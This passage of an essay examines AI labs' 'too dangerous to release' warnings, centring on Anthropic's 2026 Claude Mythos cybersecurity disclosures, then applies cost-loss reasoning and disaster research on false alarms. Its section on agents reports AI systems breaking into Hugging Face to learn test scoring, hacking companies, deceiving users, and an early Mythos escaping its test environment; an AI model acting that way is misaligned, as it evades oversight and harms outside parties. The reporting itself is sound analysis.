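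The evidence suggests that the centre made a mistake rather than deliberately misled people. A group that wanted to hide how many people its rules would affect would be unlikely to publish the exact figures that revealed it, and the centre soon dropped the token trigger and reworded the claim. The error also made the rules look less burdensome than they were, which is a different fault from making AI look more dangerous.

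1a3orn suspected that safety groups sent their strictest proposals to officials and said little about them to the public. In the summer of 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organizations had stayed quietly neutral about open models, and that the few whose proposals would rule out such models described this as collateral damage. He wanted them to admit the damage instead of covering it up.

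## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026, seven years after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public. It gave access only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement, were now among Anthropic's leaders.

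Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

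Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a computer, steal data or take control. Finding these flaws and writing programs that take advantage of them (exploits) used to require rare skill. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at both. It expected other developers, possibly including less careful ones, to have similar models before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

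This warning is more specific than most. Anthropic named one model and one kind of harm, and others could immediately test its claims about the model's abilities. But its forecast of harm gave no amount, date or probability. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output.

### Thousands of flaws

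Anthropic published its evidence on the day of the announcement. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using the model to search widely used programs for unreported flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In total, the model reported thousands of flaws that it rated as serious.

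More than 99% of these flaws were still unrepaired, so the researchers could not describe them without helping attackers. Instead, they published hashes, short codes computed from a document. When they later release a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the researchers had the document in April. This protects against invented discoveries, but readers in April still had to take most of the flaws on trust.

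Security experts hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In a larger check, reported on 22 May, Anthropic and six outside firms examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model rated as serious would actually be serious.

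By then Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated serious. Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Organizations that got Mythos early may have had some reason to praise it, but Mozilla is unlikely to have repaired flaws that weren't real.

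Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers were more concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks than by its ability to find them. The gap between the two models was widest in turning flaws into attacks.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step simulated attack that the institute later used on open models, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

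| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in one part of Firefox | 2 | 181 |
| Fully updated programs it took complete control of, in about 1,000 projects | 0 | 10 |
| Score on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |

### GPT-2 and Mythos side by side

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
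|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | Cyberattacks |
| Evidence at the announcement | Writing samples and language tests | Unknown flaws found, exploits written |
| Outside confirmation | Partner institutions, months later | A government institute and software companies, within weeks |
| Who could copy it | Students, within about six months | A few large companies |
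| General release | After almost nine months, with the weights | A similar model after nine weeks, with safeguards and without the weights |
| Developer | Non-profit laboratory | Company preparing to sell shares |

In 2024 Clark regretted that OpenAI had warned about impersonation without testing how well GPT-2 could do it. Anthropic measured the ability it was warning about before issuing its warning. That ability was also easier to test, because a flaw either lets someone crash a program or does not, whereas a fake article does harm only if people read and believe it.

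Copying Mythos was also much harder than copying GPT-2, which students could rebuild because OpenAI had published its design. Anthropic did not disclose the size, design or training data of the Mythos models it launched in June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and no student could have paid for the training. But large rivals didn't need to copy Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought a similar jump in hacking ability in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restraint was still useful, because OpenAI also gave only vetted users unrestricted access, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes. In July, the best open-weight model still could not write the hardest exploits in government tests.

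Critics saw a pattern because some of the same people were involved in withholding both GPT-2 and Claude Mythos. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Clark had all signed the GPT-2 post. He wrote that they had been running "literally the same play for seven years", which he summed up as "Scare, hype, release." The overlap is real, but people who sincerely think that some models are dangerous will also probably withhold more than one in their careers.

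Anthropic had a stronger commercial motive than OpenAI had in 2019. It planned to charge partners for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, and by early June it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Investors pay more for a company whose product they believe is powerful, and Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. But Anthropic also kept its best product from most of its customers for nine weeks, which must have cost it sales. The motive is a reason to check Anthropic's claims carefully, and outsiders who checked them found that most of the flaws were real.

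### How new was the danger?

A more technical objection is that Mythos was only somewhat better than models already on sale. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman had called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, replied in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that security researchers had worried about such abilities for years. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given, and Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown ones. Newport called the rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on CyberGym "solid incremental progress".

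Newport is right that the ability was not new, but steady progress on single tasks can suddenly increase how often whole attacks succeed. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time will complete the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 90% per step, it will do so in about 35%. This may partly explain why Mythos improved modestly on CyberGym but wrote 181 exploits where its predecessor had written two.

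Newport cites the researcher Philo Groves, who noted that the Firefox attack worked only with certain common security features turned off. The 181 exploits therefore do not show that an ordinary user's browser could be breached.

The critics' most striking evidence came from Stanislav Fort, an AI security expert. He gave eight small, cheap open-weight models the code in which Mythos had found an old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight found it. But a reader of Newport's article objected that Fort's company, Aisle, had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. That made the flaw far easier to find than if they had had to search the whole codebase. Aisle itself called the result an upper bound on what these models could do alone. The experiment shows that someone who already knows where to look doesn't need Mythos, but it doesn't show that withholding Mythos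 was pointless.

(The reader also pointed out that Newport had counted this evidence twice, because a similar finding he credited to the head of Hugging Face came from Aisle's experiment.)

Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say about their models until others have verified it. That is a reasonable rule, and the AI Security Institute's tests provided much of that verification. They also support part of his case, since the institute described Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

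In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), the technology writer Om Malik objects to the model's name. The Greek word *mythos* means a story that people accept without checking, and Malik took the name as an invitation to accept Anthropic's claims the same way. His criticism fits some of Amodei's writing, such as the description of AI as an "inevitable" rite of passage for humanity, but not the claims about software flaws, which Anthropic's partners could confirm by looking at their own code.

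Several people who knew the earlier episode thought the caution was justified this time. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, "but in this case I expect their caution is warranted". The article also quotes two maintainers of important software who had noticed a change before Mythos was announced. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written reports of flaws had been laughably bad until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Their accounts are good evidence that the danger was growing, though neither was describing Mythos in particular.

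In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI held GPT-2 back in 2019 as a general precaution because it did not know what the model could do, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind. He admits that he is taking Anthropic's word for this. He does so because the company had demonstrated real software flaws, the biggest technology firms were cooperating, and a false claim would quickly have backfired. These are good reasons to believe that Mythos could do what Anthropic said. They are weaker support for his forecast that an open release would have caused "chaos", because that also depends on how many criminals would have used the model and how fast companies would have repaired their software.

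### A public version after nine weeks

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, to the general public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released that day only to its security partners, but with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and if a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

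Marcus took the release as proof that the warning had been theatre. He wrote that the world had not ended, and that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and released the model. The timing gives him some support. On 22 May Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards, and 18 days later it declared its own robust enough. The release came just over a week after the share filing, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the reason was greater confidence in the safeguards.

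The release undermines the original warning only if the public got the ability Anthropic had warned about. Anthropic's tests suggest that most people did not. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in that test. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would get round the safeguards on any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out such tricks, and hoped to make them slow and costly enough that it would catch people before they did much harm.

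Fable 5 is therefore consistent with what Anthropic had announced in April, whereas OpenAI ended its delay in 2019 by publishing GPT-2's weights with no safeguards at all. Anthropic also widened access to the unblocked models gradually. It added about 150 organizations in early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it opened three levels of access to qualified security professionals. (The US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both June models for almost three weeks, according to an analysis in Lawfare.)

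Still, Anthropic had some responsibility for the impression it left. People who had read in April about a model too dangerous to release saw a version on sale in June, and few would have studied the classifiers. Amodei was still defending the decision that autumn. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Fable 5 was released only nine weeks after the announcement, so he must have been counting time before April as well.

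### Repairs, outages and attacks

One part of Anthropic's warning came true within weeks, as AI found flaws faster than people could repair them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had repaired 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. This was an early count, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but Anthropic admitted that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers.

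The clearest test of the fear of mass attacks came in October. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers published emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites installed them. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

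By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). It would still be unfair to call the worst fears a false alarm. Developers rushed out fixes and large sites protected themselves, so the warning may have prevented some of the harm. Five days is also too short to judge, since many websites install fixes late or never.

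Few people had predicted the harm that came in November. Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email service failed, the US aviation authority grounded every flight in the country, and the National Security Agency lost its classified internal network. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Vulnageddon’ Arrives*, counts seven such failures in those six days. All the organizations denied that hackers were the cause, and most blamed a faulty upgrade or repair.

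Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, attributed the outages to rushed repairs. She wrote that AI had tripled the rate at which people discovered flaws, and that companies were breaking things in their hurry to fix them. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) describes a later news report that supports her. The report's three anonymous sources said that bank executives and the security agency had told members of Congress that the failures came from attempts to repair weaknesses found by AI models.

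If that is right, the failures were a side effect of taking the danger seriously. In May Anthropic had advised companies to test and install patches faster. This is sensible when attackers may soon exploit a flaw, but less testing lets more bad patches through. People preparing for the Year 2000 bug, by contrast, had years to test their work.

In June, Marcus had reminded readers that he had told them not to panic, but now he sounded alarmed. In *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that AI appeared to be partly responsible for the failures. The two views are consistent, because nobody has traced the failures to Mythos in particular. But his change of tone shows that two quiet months after April could prove little about AI and security.

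Real attacks also multiplied that month. The US Air Force and several other federal agencies were among the victims, according to a CBS News report quoted in Slashdot's *More Cyberattacks. But Will They Force Us To Better Secure Our Systems?* (2026). *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance among the events of a few weeks. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying the country was "not under systemic attack". Losses of billions are severe, but it is hard to know how many of these attacks would have failed without AI. Anthropic's forecast of more frequent and more destructive attacks looks much more plausible than it did in April, but it is too early to call it confirmed.

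### Agents that exceed their orders

Other warnings in 2026 were about what AI agents might do without a criminal's help. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) linked the incident to a threat that experts had long feared.

In *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, the researcher John Thickstun suspects another advertisement. He goes back to GPT-2 and argues that when OpenAI proclaims the dangers of AI, "investors will hear how powerful it is". He may be right about investors, but this story is hard to dismiss as marketing. The break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, and METR investigated it. By early August Anthropic had found that its own models had hacked into three companies' systems, according to Rozen and Alper. In November California sued OpenAI over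 the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported, and companies seeking publicity would probably avoid that kind of legal risk.

Thickstun's suspicion is more useful when applied to the word "rogue", which suggests a machine in revolt. The agents did break into Hugging Face, but apparently to learn how the test was scored.

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did badly in alignment tests. It deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks they had authorized, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic gave a different reason for withholding GPT-2 and Mythos, which was that people might misuse a model that worked well. Astra's test results are also poor advertising, since few customers want an assistant that deceives them.

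Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, found it peculiar that people debated OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) that no one would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's goodwill alone. Since the public never used the model, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether shelving it prevented any harm. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

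### Staff doubts in November

The 2019 phrase "too dangerous to release" returned again on 24 November, when Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) used the phrase in its headline. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. According to *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), some staff wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others asked whether to train them at all.

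Two dozen sources are good evidence that the staff are worried, but not that their worry is justified. Nobody outside the companies can test the models, and the reports contain no results like those Anthropic published with Mythos. In that respect the warning is closer to OpenAI's in 2019. But the staff know the models far better than their critics do, so it would be rash to dismiss them because GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

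Keeping a model private may not be enough if they are right. In response to the report, Anthropic said that holding a model inside a company does not make it safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and an early version of Mythos Preview escaped its closed test environment and posted details of how it did so on public websites. In 2019, OpenAI worried mainly about what strangers would do with a program that could only write, but a laboratory that withholds a model from every customer now may still have to stop the model itself from doing harm.

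## When a warning is worth giving despite false alarms

The employees who doubted their companies' newest models in November 2026 may turn out to be wrong, and critics would then have another false alarm to cite. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people are too afraid of raising false alarms. She argues that if a wolf attack harms a village a hundred times as much as an alarm does, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms for every attack they prevent. At that rate the hundred alarms, 99 false and one true, do exactly as much harm as the attack would have.

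Several people have asked Grace whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some early GPT model. Her first impulse was to say that she knew of nobody who had. She now thinks this was a bad answer, because it implies that even one false alarm is shameful. People who believe that will keep quiet about any danger they are unsure of, and others will be warned only about dangers that are already obvious. Yet a warning about a danger with a 5% chance of occurring will usually turn out to be a false alarm, even if the person who gave it judged the chance perfectly.

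Grace admits that someone could use this reasoning to excuse any number of false alarms, by saying after each one that the danger was always unlikely. Her remedy is to collect a long record of each person's or movement's forecasts and score them.

### Who pays for the alarm

The main objection to Grace's argument is that the shepherd and his neighbours have different amounts at stake. One of her readers imagined a shepherd for whom an attack is a hundred times as bad as an alarm, and neighbours for whom it is only ten times as bad. The shepherd will want to call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but the neighbours will want to come only if it is above 10%. If he keeps calling at 5%, they will sensibly stop coming, and they may then stay at home when he is almost certain. This can happen even if he never lies or misjudges the odds.

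Disputes about AI involve the same conflict. Most people who signed the 2023 pause letter would have lost little from a six-month pause, while the laboratories would have lost sales and their customers would have waited longer for better models. Laboratories have the opposite bias, because they keep the profits from a new model but would bear only a small part of the damage from a disaster. Campaigners will therefore tend to warn earlier than the public would want, and companies will tend to warn later.

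A false alarm can also do harm that the person who raised it never sees. In January 2018 an official mistakenly sent people in Hawaii an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. Nickolas Jones and a colleague studied more than a million tweets by people who probably lived there and found that many stayed anxious after the alert turned out to be false, according to UCI News.

### The cost-loss rule

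Meteorologists have a standard way of deciding when a warning is worth giving. Call the probability of the harm p, the loss it would cause L, and the cost of protecting against it C. If people always respond and the response always works, a warning is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost:

p × L > C

The warning threshold is then C/L. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this to the fable. An alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, worth $10 an hour, for a total of $60. A wolf eats three sheep worth $200 each, for a loss of $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his alarms might be false. The villagers stopped believing him after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that, if he was honest, he may have overestimated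 how rational they were.

Real audiences respond imperfectly, and a false alarm may make them respond less next time. To allow for this, let q be the share of people who respond, and let k be the cost of the trust that a false alarm destroys. A false alarm happens with probability 1 − p, so the rule becomes:

p × q × L > C + (1 − p) × k

Suppose the event would do 1,000 units of harm, issuing a warning does 1 unit, and 80% of people respond. If false alarms don't reduce trust, the warning is worth giving at any probability above 0.125%. If each false alarm also does 9 units of harm by reducing trust, the threshold rises to about 1.2%, roughly ten times as high. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the harm from lost trust, k, can matter far more than the direct harm of issuing the warning.

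(The rule assumes that an alarm costs the same however many people respond, as when a city closes its schools. In Roulston and Smith's model only the people who respond pay. A fixed q then makes no difference to the threshold, because someone who ignores the warning goes unprotected but also saves the cost. With k at 9, the threshold is still about 1.2%.)

A loss of trust matters because fewer people will respond to a later true warning. Suppose one more equally bad attack is certain to come. If a false alarm now lowers the share of people who respond to the warning about that attack by 0.9 percentage points, it adds 0.009 × 1,000 = 9 to the expected loss, which is the value of k in the example. So a fall in trust too small for most surveys to detect is enough to raise the threshold tenfold.

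Lost trust matters even for warnings about human extinction, which many people argue would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it justifies a warning. If the loss in the example is a million instead of a thousand, the expected harm from lost trust also grows a thousandfold, because the later warning that people might ignore is about an equally large loss. The threshold therefore falls only from about 1.2% to 1.1%. It would fall much further, to about 0.1%, if the later attack had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. Someone giving a first warning about extinction therefore has a reason to be careful if they expect several more occasions to warn.

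Staying silent can also reduce trust. Forecasters who miss a tornado lose some of the public's confidence, and a laboratory that said nothing before a disaster would lose much more. This lowers the threshold again. The rule can't be used to determine which effect is larger, since that depends on how people react.

Roulston and Smith studied what happens when people respond less as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version of their model, all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. If that threshold is 1%, only 1% of people respond, and the warnings prevent about 1% of the losses. If the forecaster waits for certainty, everyone responds, but the forecaster almost never warns. When protection is very cheap, the best threshold is about 58%, which prevents about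 38% of the losses. Britain's weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time, far higher than the simple rule would suggest.

The 58% threshold depends on an invented relationship between false alarms and response, and on confident forecasts being common, so it doesn't follow that people who fear an AI catastrophe should wait until they are 58% sure before warning others. Roulston and Smith also examined rare events, for which forecasters seldom have high confidence. For these events, raising the threshold reduced the total cost by less than 5% when the audience was very intolerant of false alarms, because the audience listened only to near-certain warnings and forecasters could give hardly any.

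### How much one failure should count

How much trust a source should lose after a failed warning depends on how likely it said the harm was, though people often talk as if the failure either destroys the source's credibility or leaves it intact.

A listener might think it equally likely that 5% or only 0.5% of a source's warnings come true. At the 5% rate, ten warnings in a row would fail with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. At the 0.5% rate, they would fail with probability 0.995^10, or about 95%. After ten failures, the listener's belief in the 5% rate should fall from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39%. That is a real loss of trust, but a small one for ten failures in a row. A single success would then raise the listener's belief in the 5% rate to about 86%, because a success is ten times as likely at that rate.

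Now suppose the source warns of an event it considers 90% likely, and the listener is unsure whether such warnings come true 90% or 9% of the time. The better source's warnings would fail 10% of the time and the worse source's 91%. One failure should lower the listener's belief that the source is the better one from 50% to about 10%. It would take about 48 failed warnings at 5% to lower it as much.

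Most of the AI warnings discussed so far stated no probability, so their audiences had to guess one. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the warnings about GPT-2, GPT-4's successors and Llama all came from one source and all failed. A listener who had taken each warning to mean a 5% chance of harm would lower their trust in the source from 50% to about 47%. A listener who had taken each to mean a 90% chance would lower it to about 0.1%. The two could read the same articles and reason equally well, yet disagree about whether to listen to the next warning.

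Both would go too far if the three failures had a common cause. The calculation treats each failure as separate evidence, but a group that makes one mistake, such as expecting criminals to adopt new models quickly, may repeat it for every model. Its failures are then mostly evidence of that one mistake, and the group may still be right about a danger that doesn't involve criminals.

A vague warning is hard to prove wrong, but it leaves the audience to guess the probability, and a headline like "too dangerous to release" encourages a high guess. Speakers can avoid this by stating the probability themselves. Grace's scored records would also need stated probabilities. One common scoring method subtracts 1 from the forecast probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 5% warning scores 0.0025 and a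 90% warning scores 0.81. If it does happen, the 5% warning scores 0.90, so a forecaster who says 5% about everything is still penalized when something happens.

### Electric shocks and hurricanes

These calculations show how people ought to react to false alarms. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied how people actually react, mostly to false alarms about dangers unrelated to AI.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did some of the first experiments on false alarms and published them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers they would get an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Volunteers were less afraid of the second threat, which Breznitz called the false alarm effect. Such experiments can measure fear by changes in heart rate, as Hess and Breznitz did in 1971 with 96 people who waited six minutes for a shock.

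Fear does not always lead to action, so Breznitz also gave volunteers a way to protect themselves. In one version, three warnings came in sequence before the shock, and people had three minutes to act. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began, so Breznitz then limited the time volunteers had to decide. These experiments show that a false alarm can weaken the reaction to a threat within a single session. They are a poor guide to how people respond to a danger to their homes, when they can look out of the window and ask the neighbours.

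Two hurricanes in 1996 provided a more realistic test. The governor of South Carolina ordered almost the same coastal evacuation for Bertha and then for Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had interviewers questioning people at the entrances of large shops. They interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach.

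Dow (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, reported that 42% of people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Hurricane Fran, though fewer should have left for Fran if the first false alarm had put people off. About three quarters did the same thing both times. Of the 21% who said they would stay for the next hurricane, 81% had stayed for both earlier storms, and only a few mentioned false alarms. Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role.

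The comparison shows that one unnecessary evacuation did not stop people from leaving when a stronger storm, Fran, came two months later. It does not rule out a cry-wolf effect, because Fran's strength may have hidden one. Perhaps 70% would have left if Bertha had never happened.

Dow and Cutter also found that 15 to 18% of people considered the Weather Channel the most reliable source, while only 6 to 8% named the governor's office. Fewer than 2% of those undecided about the next hurricane said they would go by official orders. People still protected themselves, but they made their own decisions using storm tracks and forecasts from television. Someone worried about AI has fewer ways to judge the risk for themselves, because the companies that make the most capable models hold most of the evidence about them.

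### Tornado warnings

There is much more data on tornado warnings. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. The share varies by location, so researchers can compare areas with higher and lower false alarm rates.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used records of deaths and injuries from 1986 onwards to compare areas with different rates of false alarms. After allowing for other influences, such as the strength of each tornado and how far ahead the warning came, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false alarms, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29%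 more deaths.

This is the most worrying result in the field, but it is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter knew how many people had died but not how many had heard the warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms might also differ in ways the records do not capture.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. The researchers estimate that when the share of warnings that are false alarms is ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone does anything to protect themselves are about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing are about 39% lower.

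But most of the people they interviewed had not noticed the false alarms. Most areas had a false-alarm share above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). These ratings also did not predict what people did. Trainor and colleagues found that people acted less in areas with more false alarms, but found no sign that people were keeping count, as the villagers do in the fable. They urged caution about the result. Only 11% of the households they tried had responded, and 31% of the people they interviewed were over 65.

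A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys with 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had acted on a warning. On average, people guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to have acted. Perhaps people who take warnings seriously also notice more false alarms, but the surveys can't test that.

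This null result is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants. About 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and most of the rest lived in counties where a very high share had been. If nearly everyone in a survey has experienced frequent false alarms, we can learn little from it about how people would behave if false alarms were rare.

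Lim and colleagues also asked people how they thought a false alarm affected them. About 58% agreed that it made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, and 44% agreed that it made them more critical, so some agreed with both. When a tornado did not come, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and they felt no more anger than during the warning itself.

These studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to respond to tornado warnings, at least in some places. They do not support the idea that one or two false alarms make everyone ignore later warnings.

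American forecasters have nevertheless tried to reduce false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they did so by adopting "a higher threshold for warning", not by becoming more skilled, so they also miss more tornadoes. Simmons thinks this trade-off can be worth it. But in survey research, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes lower trust in the weather service, as false alarms do.

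### Forecasts with a stated probability

The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn compared the two remedies, fewer false alarms and stated probabilities, in a laboratory. Each of 354 students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, the student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 to salt the roads. If the student did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $5,000 penalty. By the cost-loss rule, it pays to salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%.

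Most students also got advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his doctoral thesis, gives the results:

| Program advised salting above | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Influence of the advice | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
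| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

(The influence of the advice compares how often students did what the program recommended with how often students without advice would have done the same. A score of 1 means it made no difference.)

Students trusted and followed the most alarmist program less than the one that warned at 20%. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, described this as the first cry-wolf effect they knew of from a controlled experiment on weather decisions. They considered the effect moderate and called false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

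Making the program less cautious than it should have been did not help. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40%, the advice had no influence at all, perhaps because the program had missed so many freezes.

Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. Among those whose program warned at 20%, the expected cost of their decisions fell from $1,050 to $991 a night. Perfect decisions would have cost $920. These students also followed the advice more, and their trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though the difference in trust could be due to chance.

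This supports Roulston and Smith's case for stating probabilities. A forecaster who only says "salt the roads" has already decided how much ice and salt matter to the listeners. Stating a 30% chance of ice leaves that decision to the listeners, who know their own circumstances. It also eases the conflict between Grace's shepherd and his neighbours.

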